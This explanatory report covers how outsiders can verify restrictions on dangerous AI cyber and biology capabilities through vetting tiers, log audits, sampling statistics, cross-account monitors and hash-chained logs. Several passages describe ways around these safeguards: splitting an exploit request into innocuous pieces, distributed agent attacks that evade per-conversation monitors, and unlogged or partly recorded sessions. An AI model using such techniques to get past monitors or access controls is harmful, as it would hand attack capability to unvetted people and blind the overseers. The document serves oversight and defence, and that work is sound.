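# Verifying Access Restrictions on Dangerous AI Capabilities: Log Audits, Jailbreak Tests and Independent Evaluators

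## Access restrictions and what there is to verify

An access restriction on an AI model is a rule, enforced by technical means, that limits who may use a dangerous capability and for what. In 2026 the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI both began to offer their strongest models for cybersecurity in this way. A bank's approved security team can have such a model write a working attack on the bank's own software. An ordinary subscriber who types the same request gets a refusal or an answer from a weaker model. The developer writes the rule, runs the software that enforces it and keeps the records of who used what, so outsiders initially have only the developer's word that the restriction holds. Verification is the attempt to get them stronger evidence.

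### Which capabilities count as dangerous

Many large developers have published a frontier safety policy, which lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the protections the company would then put in place. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these policies and finds explicit capability thresholds in nine. The most common threats in the policies are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The access restrictions now in use cover cyberattacks, biology and chemistry.

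The definitions mostly depend on how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Under OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, a model reaches the "High" level in biology when it meaningfully helps a novice (anyone with a basic technical background) make a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" when it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when it can complete the whole engineering cycle without a human. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* gives an idea of what Critical involves in cybersecurity. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model was able to write working exploits of every severity for previously unknown flaws, and to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets.

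No filter can act directly on these definitions of harm, because a filter works on the text of a request. The developer therefore has to translate the threshold into kinds of request. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* listed ransomware and mass data theft among the activities that Anthropic blocked by default and did not open through its ordinary application form. Anthropic also blocked vulnerability exploitation and the building of offensive security tools by default, but defenders could apply to have these opened. A verifier can check whether the developer enforces its list. It is harder to determine whether the list captures the harm that the threshold describes, and even a perfect audit of enforcement would not show this.

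### Why developers restrict instead of withholding

A security engineer has to find a flaw before patching it, and often has to show that it can be exploited, but an attacker can use the same work. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it gave this dual use as a reason for its safeguards, saying that queries that help a security professional or a biologist could be dangerous coming from someone else. OpenAI similarly holds that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI adds that defensive capabilities should not be concentrated in a few hands, because attackers will find the flaws that defenders had no tools to find.

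Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as a way for AI companies to control their most cyber-capable models while still selling them, and noted that it makes the companies partly responsible for deciding which defenders get the strongest tools. A company that charges by use has some financial interest in approving customers, which seems reason enough to have someone else review its approvals.

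Developers do not yet know how to remove a dangerous ability from a model well. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, that removing a capability entirely "has so far remained elusive technically" and might damage beneficial uses too much to be practical. Developers instead use safeguards, meaning any measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as training it to refuse, putting filters around it and banning accounts. The model usually still has the ability. Researchers call an ability that a model has but does not normally show a latent capability, and most of the difficulty in verifying access restrictions comes from latent capabilities.

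### One model in two versions

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the clearest case because they are the same underlying model. Fable 5 is the public version. Separate AI systems called classifiers check requests for potential misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is notified. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 is the version with the cyber safeguards lifted for approved organisations. It went first to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The programme began in April 2026 with about 50 partners and later added about 150 more organisations, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic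 later suspended both models, then restored them.

"Safeguards-off" access can mean that only some safeguards are removed. Anthropic planned a version for biologists without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still in place. A verifier who knows that a laboratory had approval must also establish which safeguards were off for that laboratory, and on what date.

The date matters because developers keep moving the boundary. When Fable 5.1 came out in September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that medical and biology questions would meet 85% fewer interventions, and that some users could see roughly 60% fewer per session in cybersecurity. The change helped customers who had complained about blocked work, but it also made a test of Fable 5's boundary weak evidence about Fable 5.1's. Anthropic has kept the same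 basic design. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page again describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as one model, and Anthropic attributes the gaps between their benchmark scores to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene.

### Tiers of vetted users

OpenAI's restrictions began with checks on users. In February 2026 it opened Trusted Access for Cyber, which let individuals verify their identity to get a model that refuses fewer requests. It launched Daybreak, its cybersecurity product suite, in May, and in August it divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. A vetted user is a person or organisation that has passed the checks for a restricted capability, and there are now several grades of vetted user. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has also moved to tiered access, with three tiers since October 2026.

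| Tier | Who may apply | What approval opens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol; GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra too, and use of GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations, by separate approval | A model trained to find and exploit flaws |
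| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, validation of vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users, reviewed with the US government | Authorised attack tests on critical systems such as power grids |

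OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits together, at different access tiers. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model under Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Blue removes the outer filters but leaves the refusals that OpenAI trained into the model, so restricting this kind of request depends almost entirely on who gets access to Red.

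The 1.5% figure comes from a test of whether GPT-5.6 Sol complied with a plain request, so it doesn't measure what the model is able to do. On ExploitBench, where an agent has to turn a flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a full exploit, OpenAI found that Sol under Daybreak Blue performed better than the specialised model in the standard setting. The general model therefore has the skill, and Daybreak Red customers are largely paying for a model that complies with requests to use it.

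### How a user gets through

Vetting begins with a usage policy. OpenAI allows Daybreak users to work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. It forbids them to resell access or to do dual-use work with malicious intent or beyond their authorisation. Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and several other activities in every tier, and asks for separate approval before a customer uses the programme to serve its own clients.

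The next step is an identity check. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, an individual shows OpenAI a government ID and goes through a know-your-customer check like those used by banks. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, also compares this to banking, where a bank ties an account to a real identity, learns what normal activity looks like, and examines riskier customers more closely. For organisations, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes an intake form, a "Know Your Business" check through the identity company Persona, and an eligibility review by OpenAI. Anthropic wants evidence of competence as well as identity. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof applies for Red Team Access with a business registration at least a year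 old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent client reference, contract or report.

Applicants also sign declarations, which OpenAI calls legal attestations. Anthropic's Red Team applicants declare that they run background checks, control the devices their staff use and replace access keys at least every seven days. Some of these promises are easier to check than others. Anthropic's console keeps a workspace inactive until its settings meet the requirements for sign-in keys, but Anthropic presumably has little evidence of the background checks beyond the signed declaration.

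Each OpenAI approval names the organisation, project and users it covers, and Daybreak Red also requires single sign-on. API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must come from approved IP addresses unless OpenAI agrees otherwise. Approved access stays off until an administrator at the customer turns it on for specific people or projects. An auditor therefore needs the customer's settings as well as OpenAI's list of approvals to determine which employees have the capability.

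The developer then monitors use. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days by default, but some customers have an exemption called zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep their requests and answers. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reported that GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rates Critical, has monitoring specific to cyber tasks and checks on whether the model's behaviour matches the user's authorisation. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies.

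### The four claims

A developer that says its restriction works is making four claims at once, and they can fail separately.

1. Only approved people reached the capability.
2. They used it for approved purposes.
3. Everyone else cannot obtain it from the versions open to them.
4. The records shown to the verifier are complete and true.

Claim 1 can fail without any attacker. OpenAI has told some individual Daybreak Blue users that a technical fault in its verification process affected their accounts; it removed their access and asked them to verify again. Stolen logins and shared accounts are more obvious ways for the claim to fail. Resale through partners makes it less clear what Claim 1 means. Shivam (2026), in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge*, reported that approved security companies may build OpenAI's cyber models into their own services,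 keeping control of the model and running their own identity checks and logging if they choose. OpenAI's records may then identify only the partner, not the people using its service.

Claim 2 is hard to verify because the text of a request often doesn't show its purpose. Two users can ask for the same exploit against the same server, one with a signed contract from the owner and one without, and the log doesn't include the contract. An auditor can look for mismatches between what a customer said it would do and what it requested, but at some point has to ask the customer to say who authorised the work.

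Claim 3 concerns jailbreaks, which are inputs or series of inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. No developer can honestly make this claim in absolute form. Anthropic called it "likely impossible" to prevent every universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that works across a wide range of blocked requests. It aimed to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it can catch them before people use them at scale. A verifier can therefore test how much skill, time and money it takes to get the capability out. "Everyone else" also includes vetted users on the lower tiers. A Daybreak Blue customer is already past the outer filters, and may be better placed than a stranger to get what OpenAI reserves for Red.

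Suppose a developer has approved two hundred firms to use the restricted version of a model, and an auditor reads a month of its access log. The log records who had access, who used it, when, and (where the developer keeps this) what they asked and what the model answered. Every session came from an approved account, and the firms were testing and patching their own systems. This is real evidence for claims 1 and 2. In the same month, a student with an ordinary subscription to the public version asked for one of the same exploits in eleven harmless-looking pieces and put them together at home. No classifier flagged the requests, which look like programming help in the public version's log and don't appear in the restricted version's log at all. The auditor could read both logs and never learn that claim 3 was false. Someone who tried to get the exploit through an ordinary account might have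 found the method in an afternoon.

A log occasionally disproves claim 3, when an investigator finds a successful jailbreak in it. A log without one can't support the claim, because it covers only what people have tried so far. Tests have the opposite gap, because weeks of failed attempts to jailbreak the public version don't show whether an employee of an approved firm lent somebody a login.

Verifying claims 1 and 2 depends on claim 4, because an auditor who reads an incomplete log may confidently reach a wrong conclusion about both. Testing claim 3 depends on it less, because the tester produces the evidence, but the tester still has to trust that the tested version is the one the public gets.

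### Who does the checking

The developer builds the model, sets the restriction and holds the records. The monitoring body, which may be a regulator, a government institute or an appointed auditor, checks that the restriction holds. An independent evaluator is a person or organisation outside the developer's control that tests or investigates a model. Monitoring bodies need access to logs and staff to read them, while evaluators need access to models and staff who are good at breaking safeguards. One institution may do both jobs, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, already works as an evaluator. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, attacked the company's safeguards and built automated systems that refined a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

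All of this assumes that the model runs on computers controlled by the developer or a cloud company working with it. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model), anyone can download them and run the model privately. A thief who copies secret weights can do the same. In either case, the developer receives no access logs of that use and has no list of approved users to check, and users can remove the model's refusals. An evaluator can still measure what the model can do, preferably before publication, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

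## How a monitoring body audits access logs

When a developer hosts its own model, its servers record each use, and a monitoring body can compare those records with the access restriction. This audit provides evidence about the developer's claims that only approved people accessed the dangerous capability and that they used it for approved purposes.

Suppose a developer has approved 5,000 accounts at several hundred security firms for the restricted version of its cyber model. People are misusing ten of those accounts, and the auditor doesn't know this. For now, assume that the log is complete and unaltered.

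### The records

According to *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, an article from the trade publisher TechTarget, a usable log entry identifies the user or AI agent, the model version and its safety filters, the time, the input, the output, the tools the model called and whether the action succeeded. An auditor also needs other records, because a request log shows that an account used the model but not whether the account was authorized to.

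| Record | What it should contain | What the auditor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved users | Person, organisation, project, tier, stated purpose, dates, name of the approver | Active accounts without a valid approval |
| Logins | Account, time, device, network address, sign-in method | Shared or stolen credentials |
| Model requests | Account, project, model version, safeguard settings, text of request and answer, tool calls | Work that doesn't fit the stated purpose |
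| Classifier flags | The flagged request, its category, the automatic response, any decision by staff | Flags that nobody followed up |
| Changes to permissions | Old and new settings, who made the change, when and why | Access that somebody widened without approval |
| Staff and contractor access | Person, model version, safeguards in force, reason | Insiders using the capability outside the programme |
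| Access to the weights | Person or machine, files read or copied, destination | A copy of the model leaving the monitored service |

The last two rows cover people who never apply to the programme. An engineer at the developer may run a version without safeguards for research, and anyone who can copy the weights can avoid the request log. Shah and colleagues recommend limiting how many people can access the weights without someone else's approval, which would also shorten the auditor's list.

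*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, adds records of computing power to the evidence for an audit. An auditor can compare the work the developer's chips did with the work recorded in the request log. A large gap may mean that somebody is running the model outside the log. The proposal also includes approval emails, request tickets, staff interviews and walkthroughs, in which the auditor follows a process from start to finish. A row on the approved list shows only that somebody entered an approval, but the ticket behind it may show whether that person looked at the applicant's documents.

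The developer may not hold all the records in one place. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Fable 5 as available through Anthropic's own products and three outside cloud services. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that when a customer uses the model through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the retained text stays with that cloud provider. In OpenAI's own API, the access tier is a setting in each request, but for Daybreak Blue on Amazon's service, the tier is part of the model's name. An auditor who searched only for the setting would presumably miss the Amazon traffic.

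### Fixing the rule

The auditor first writes down which access rules should have applied to each model on each date. This can be difficult because access depends on the model, the workspace's approval and the user's settings. OpenAI normally gives a Daybreak Blue user the standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, but the same user can get fewer refusals if the organisation's workspace has Daybreak Red approval. That exception doesn't apply to GPT-6.2 Astra, which requires Red. In OpenAI's coding app, even after the customer's administrator has turned access on, the user must turn on a setting that is off by default.

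A Blue user's request to an Astra model with reduced safeguards could therefore be a violation or be allowed. To tell which, the auditor needs the model version, the user's tier, the workspace's tier and the setting on the request, all as they were at the time of the request. If the developer changed the rule during the audit period, the auditor needs both versions of the rule.

Some rules translate directly into database queries. For example, software can check every request in the log against the rule "No request to GPT-6.2 Astra had reduced safeguards unless the workspace had Red approval and the user had Red enabled." It can't do the same for "Users test only systems they own or have permission to test," because the log has no field for permission. Separating these two kinds of rule early helps the auditor save scarce reading time for the rules that software can't fully check.

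### Matching accounts to approvals

The auditor next compares the accounts that used the restricted model with the list of approved users, and checks that each approval was valid on the day of use. In the invented programme, this check covers all 5,000 accounts and takes little work. Use without approval is either a violation or a clerical error. Unused approved accounts also deserve some attention, because their owners may not notice if someone else starts using them.

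The credentials the developer approved determine what counts as a match. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, a contract for organisations, defines them as the organisation's ID, its API keys (strings of characters that software presents instead of a login) and the IDs of specific users. A match on the organisation's ID shows only that the firm had approval, while a match on an API key shows that some software held the key. If forty employees reach the model through an internal tool with one key, the developer's log may show a single user, and the auditor will need the firm's records to tell them apart.

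The approved list can also be wrong, because a fraudster who obtained approval with a fake company would pass the matching test. The auditor should therefore sample approvals and use the evidence on file to recheck whether the company exists, whether the applicant worked there, and whether the reviewer had the required documents. The auditor can similarly match each use by staff or contractors to a named person and a recorded reason.

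### Shared and stolen credentials

Someone other than the approved user may be using an account. Login records offer some clues, such as activity in two distant cities within an hour, or a new device followed by a sudden change in the kind of work. Each clue has innocent explanations. The user may have a VPN that disguises their location, a new laptop, or an AI agent that they left running overnight. These patterns are therefore enough to justify contacting a customer, but not accusing them.

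OpenAI's list of approved network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber makes a stolen API key much less useful to an outsider, who would also have to route requests through the customer's network. The list doesn't stop an approved user's colleague from using a borrowed login, because the colleague is on the same network.

The addendum requires customers to tell OpenAI immediately if they reasonably suspect that someone has used their credentials without authorisation. An auditor can compare those reports with the login records. If several hundred firms made no reports in a year, that alone would be suspicious, because employees often lose laptops and change jobs.

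### Comparing use with the stated purpose

The auditor can compare a customer's requests with its application. OpenAI's customers warrant that the information in their application is true, and they must report material changes. If a firm applied to test a hospital's booking system but its requests concern the controllers in a water plant, either the firm has a new client that it should have reported or somebody is working outside the approval.

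Software can do much of the first pass by sorting requests by target and type of task, then listing the accounts whose requests differ most from the work described in their applications for access. This works only if the applications are specific. "Security testing" fits almost any request to a cyber model, so this part of the audit is nearly useless if the developer accepts descriptions that vague.

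### How many accounts to read

At some point a person has to read what users asked and what the model answered. Nobody can read everything, so the auditor draws a sample.

If the auditor picks 300 of the 5,000 accounts at random, each of the ten misused accounts has a 94% chance of being left out. The chance that all ten are left out is about 0.94¹⁰, or 54%, so the auditor has about a 46% chance of picking at least one. To raise that to 95%, the auditor would have to sample about 1,300 accounts, more than four times as many. This comes from solving (1 − f)¹⁰ = 0.05 for the sampled fraction f, which gives f ≈ 0.26.

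A real auditor doesn't know how many accounts are misused. After reading n accounts and finding no misuse, the auditor wants to know how common it could still be. If a share p of all accounts is misused, the chance of drawing n clean ones is about (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

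If an auditor reads 300 randomly chosen accounts and finds no misuse, the 95% upper bound on the misuse rate is about 1%. If the rate were higher than that, a sample this size would come out clean less than one time in twenty. But 1% of 5,000 accounts is still 50, so the result is quite good evidence against widespread misuse and very little evidence against the ten cases that actually exist.

The calculation also assumes that readers recognise the misuse they see. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If readers recognise only half of the misused accounts they review, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 300 drops from 46% to 26%. The sample needed for a 95% chance rises to about 2,600, and the upper bound doubles to 6/n. An auditor could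 estimate the recognition rate by mixing invented cases of misuse into the sample and counting how many the readers catch.

An auditor who reads a random sample of accounts will spend most of the time on honest users, and so may prefer to read suspicious accounts instead. Suppose a risk score based on login anomalies, flags and mismatched purposes puts eight of the ten misused accounts among the 500 highest-scoring accounts. If the auditor reads 300 of those 500, chosen at random, the chance of missing all eight is below 0.1%. This is a far better way to find misuse than sampling the whole programme.

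If the auditor finds nothing, the 3/n bound no longer applies to the programme as a whole, because the other 4,500 accounts had no chance of selection. A new kind of misuse would probably be in those accounts, since a score built on known patterns will tend to rank it low.

The auditor could split the 300 accounts, taking 200 from the riskiest 500 and 100 from the rest. This gives about a 98% chance of picking at least one of the eight. But if all 100 accounts from the low-risk group are clean, the upper bound for that group is 3%, or 135 accounts. Splitting the sample makes the auditor much more likely to catch somebody, but gives a weaker guarantee than the plain random sample, which has an upper bound of 50 accounts.

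Weighted sampling can still produce a valid estimate for the whole programme if every account has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The auditor weights each finding by the inverse of that chance, so a misused account with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system for online platforms that uses machine learning to draw probability samples, labels the content with a language model, and produces daily estimates with confidence intervals. The calculation is more complicated than 3/n, and labelling errors affect the result. A small monitoring body may find it simpler to draw one random sample to calculate the bound and run a separate targeted search to find cases of misuse.

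The auditor should choose which accounts to sample, because a developer that makes the choice can pick accounts with no violations. Brundage and colleagues recommend random sampling of logs as one protection against selective disclosure. They propose months-long audits as a near-term goal for leading developers, but acknowledge that these audits would still miss problems in systems the auditors hadn't sampled.

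### Following up flags

Auditors can run a classifier on every session instead of a sample, but because misuse is rare, most of the sessions it flags are likely to be honest. If one in 100,000 sessions is misuse, ten million sessions contain 100 cases. A classifier that catches 99% of misuse and wrongly flags 1% of honest sessions would flag 99 of those cases and about 100,000 honest sessions, so roughly one flag in a thousand would be a true case.

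Checking every flag would take more than 8,000 hours at five minutes each. Reviewers who have closed several hundred false alarms in a row may also stop reading carefully and miss a real case.

Reducing false alarms helps far more than detecting more misuse. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% leaves about 1,000 false alarms, so that one flag in eleven is real, while raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% finds only one more case. An auditor told that a classifier is "99% accurate" should therefore ask for its false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic and the share of past flags that turned out to be real misuse.

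In restricted programmes, approved security testers write exploits as part of their job, so a classifier that looks for exploits will flag much of their normal work. The useful signal is usually a flag combined with something else, such as a target that the customer never mentioned or a login from a new place. Grouping flags by account also helps, since a hundred flags on one account can come from a single investigation.

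The auditor can draw a sample of closed flags instead of repeating all of the developer's reviews. For each flag, it can check how long the flag stayed open, what the reviewer looked at and whether the evidence justified closing it. The random sample of accounts, most of which have no flags, gives some indication of what the classifier missed.

For some customers, the developer's staff can't read the flagged text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which runs automated checks across related requests while the customer keeps control of the content. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert, and the customer decides whether to share more. An auditor at OpenAI could count the alerts and check whether the company acted on them, but would need the customer's cooperation to judge whether an alert was correct.

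### Reporting the result

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to state their scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations, and want the company to have a chance to correct factual errors before the reports are issued. For a log audit, the scope should include the exact rule, the dates and model versions, which checks covered every record, and how the auditor sampled records for the other checks.

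The audit report should state how much misuse the check could have missed, because readers will take "We found no misuse" to mean that there was none. For the invented programme, the conclusion could be: "All 5,000 accounts had valid approvals. We read a random sample of 300 and recognised no misuse, which is compatible with misuse of up to about 50 accounts." The report should also say what the developer refused to provide. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should, like financial auditors, draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They also argue that findings should lapse when the underlying assumptions stop holding, which for an access restriction could happen with the next model release.

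### What a complete log still doesn't show

A project split across several requests, like the student's exploit in eleven pieces, can get past even a perfect reader who sees one request at a time, because honest programmers ask for the same pieces every day. Anthropic says it analyses requests together because of this kind of problem, and that large patterns such as state-sponsored espionage or data extortion are visible only when its classifiers can look across many requests.

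Spreading the pieces over several accounts makes the misuse even harder to detect and undermines the sampling calculation. The 46% figure holds only if an auditor who reads a misused account can recognize the misuse. If ten accounts each hold a tenth of one project, the auditor may well read one of them and see nothing wrong. A random sample of 300 has only about a 12% chance of including two or more of the ten, and the auditor would then have to notice that they belong together. When accounts are read separately, the rule of three therefore gives no upper bound on the rate of this kind of misuse.

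In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested automated monitors with an attack they built on cybersecurity exercises. It divided the work among AI agents, none of which had the full task. A standard monitor, which judges one conversation at a time, caught this attack only about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack.

Dual-use work creates a different gap. The log doesn't record whether the target's owner gave permission, and it ends when the model delivers its answer, so it doesn't show whether the user then patched the flaw or attacked somebody with it. More detailed logging by the developer wouldn't fix this, because these facts never pass through its servers.

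### Linking accounts

Monitors can counter split requests by searching for related activity across accounts. Brown and colleagues built a monitor that does this as traffic arrives. It gives each request a suspicion score, converts the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups it with similar requests from any account. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model assesses the most suspicious ones together to determine whether they form an attack. Most requests never reach this step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no added delay.

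To test it, they hid attack conversations among 100 times as many harmless ones. The monitor caught 65.8% of the attack campaigns while wrongly refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. The best standard monitor caught 55% at the same false-alarm rate. The new monitor caught more, between 81.1% and 87.2%, when there were only ten times as many harmless conversations as attack conversations.

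This is an improvement, but the test was much easier than auditing the ten million sessions above, where honest traffic outnumbers misuse by about 100,000 to one. At a false-alarm rate of 1.47%, the method would flag about 147,000 honest sessions. The test also counted exploit exercises as forbidden and ordinary software work as allowed. In a programme for approved security testers, honest users do exploit work too, so they would be harder to distinguish from those misusing the system. The method looks more promising for choosing what a human auditor reads than for blocking requests automatically.

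Six people who fully understood how the monitor worked then spent two months attacking successive versions of it. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts, because attackers reused variants of the same attempt under different user IDs. Brown and colleagues still concluded that an attacker who works hard to disguise a task can hide evidence and complete part of the task.

Similar requests don't prove that one party controls the accounts, either. Ten accounts asking related questions may belong to one attacker or to ten students on the same course. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same log could come from separate innocent users or from one party pooling the answers, so an auditor needs further evidence of identity or authorisation to tell which.

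Vetting provides some of the evidence needed to link accounts, but it reduces users' privacy. Someone who wants ten accounts in a restricted programme must pass ten identity checks or find accomplices, while ten accounts on the public version of a model may require little more than ten email addresses. Linking is therefore most reliable for approved users, whom the developer already knows, and least reliable for the people the restriction is meant to keep out.

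### Reviewing whole projects

A reader can also review everything one customer did over several weeks and work out what it adds up to. This gives a fair chance of catching a project split into parts within one account, or an approved project that gradually turned into something else. The method is slow: if each account takes a working day, the sample of 300 would take one person more than a year. The reader also has to know enough about security to recognise the finished project from its parts.

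The log may also cover too short a period. Anthropic keeps text from Mythos-class models for 30 days by default, so an auditor who visits once would see about a third of a three-month project, plus any older text that Anthropic kept because a system had flagged it or the law required it. The log wouldn't include parts of the project that the user wrote by hand or obtained from another company's model.

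### Asking for proof of authorisation

When the log doesn't show whether work was legitimate, the auditor can ask the user to show who authorized it. A security firm should be able to produce a contract that names the system, the dates and a contact at the system's owner. The auditor should then contact the owner using details found independently, since someone who forges a contract can also supply a false phone number.

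OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* requires applicants to be willing to provide further information both before and after they receive access. The addendum lets the company demand more documents as a condition of continued use. These contractual rights belong to OpenAI, so a monitoring body without powers of its own would have to ask OpenAI to exercise them.

Some legitimate users can't document their work. A researcher who looks for flaws in open-source software on their own machine doesn't need anyone's permission, so they have no contract to show an auditor and can only explain what they were doing. Security firms may also have promised to keep their clients' names confidential. Treating every missing document as misuse would push out these users, but accepting any plausible explanation would let in people who can make up a convincing one.

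Even a genuine contract doesn't prove that an exploit was used only where the contract allowed. The contract may cover one server for two weeks in March. If an employee later uses the same exploit on a different company's server, the logged request and the contract on file will both still look normal, and the owner of that server will probably be the first person able to notice.

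## Whether the logs can be trusted

The audit described so far assumes a complete and unaltered log, but the developer writes the log and has a commercial interest in the auditor finding nothing wrong. Somebody at the company could edit an entry, delete it or invent one. The server may also never have recorded a session. Cryptography makes edits and deletions easy to detect. Finding an unrecorded session is much harder, because the auditor has to infer it from evidence outside the log.

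### Hash chains

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. For the functions in common use, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. A hash can therefore serve as a fingerprint of a log entry.

Logging software builds a hash chain as follows:

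1. It hashes the first entry.
2. It joins that hash to the text of the second entry and hashes the two together.
3. It joins the result to the third entry, hashes again, and continues to the end of the log.

The latest hash depends on every earlier entry. If an employee edits entry 400, every hash from that point on changes.

Chaining the log entries with hashes doesn't by itself prevent tampering, because the developer can edit an entry and recalculate the rest of the chain in seconds. The developer also has to send the latest hash to an outsider at fixed intervals, for example to the monitoring body every hour. The monitoring body can't learn what customers asked from the hashes, but when it later gets the log, it can recalculate the chain and compare it with the hashes it received. This reveals any change made to an entry after the hash covering it was sent, but not a change made before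 then.

### Merkle trees

Checking a single entry against the end of a chain requires recalculating every later step, up to a million in a log of a million entries. A Merkle tree makes this check much shorter. The software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing until one hash remains, called the root. The developer sends the root to the outsider.

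In a log with eight entries, an auditor who wants to check entry 3 does the following:

1. The auditor hashes entry 3.
2. The developer supplies the hash of entry 4. The auditor joins the two and hashes them.
3. The developer supplies the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. The auditor joins it to the previous result and hashes again.
4. The developer supplies the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor joins and hashes once more, and compares the result with the root.

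If the two roots match, entry 3 was in the log when the developer sent the root. The proof took three hashes because the log has eight entries, and 8 is 2³. A log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is about a million. The auditor sees only the text of entry 3, which protects privacy when the other entries belong to customers who aren't involved in the investigation.

The developer can use a similar proof to show that today's tree contains all of yesterday's tree unchanged. The outsiders who receive roots have to compare them to catch a developer that shows different versions of the log to different people. Certificate transparency, the system of public logs for website security certificates, already uses Merkle trees with outside witnesses.

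### Events that nobody recorded

Neither structure can show that the developer recorded every event. If an engineer runs the restricted model on a server with logging switched off, the log gets no entry and the chain remains valid. A false entry written at the time of the event will also pass every check, because the software hashes whatever text it receives.

As a partial remedy, the server could return a signed receipt with each answer. A customer whose receipt has no matching log entry could then prove the omission. Honest security firms might check their receipts, but a customer who had arranged to keep its use out of the logs would have no reason to report the missing entries.

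The auditor can also test the log by opening ordinary accounts, sending 300 requests at random times and checking whether all of them appear. If they do, the rule of three from the sampling calculation gives an upper bound of about 1% on the share of requests lost at random. This is a good test for faulty logging software but a poor one for deliberate omissions, because a developer that leaves one favoured customer out of the log will still record the auditor's requests.

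An entry can also be genuine but cover only part of the event. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) describe a company that hashed the contents of 3,413 public web addresses. The company had to exclude 82 addresses because its software might have read only part of the page. For 74 of them, the software had stopped reading at exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes, so the hashes were correct only for the beginning of each page.

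An access log could similarly cut off long answers or leave out tool calls. Ghanem and Al-Bander want every record that supports a conclusion to state whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what the record-keeper excluded and why. Without such a statement, the auditor can draw conclusions only about the part the record covers.

### Attestation by the serving hardware

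To show that a server records every session, the developer can have the server's hardware produce a signed statement, called an attestation, that proves which software the server is running. Attestation relies on a chip with a secret key and a protected area of memory that the machine's owner can't read or change.

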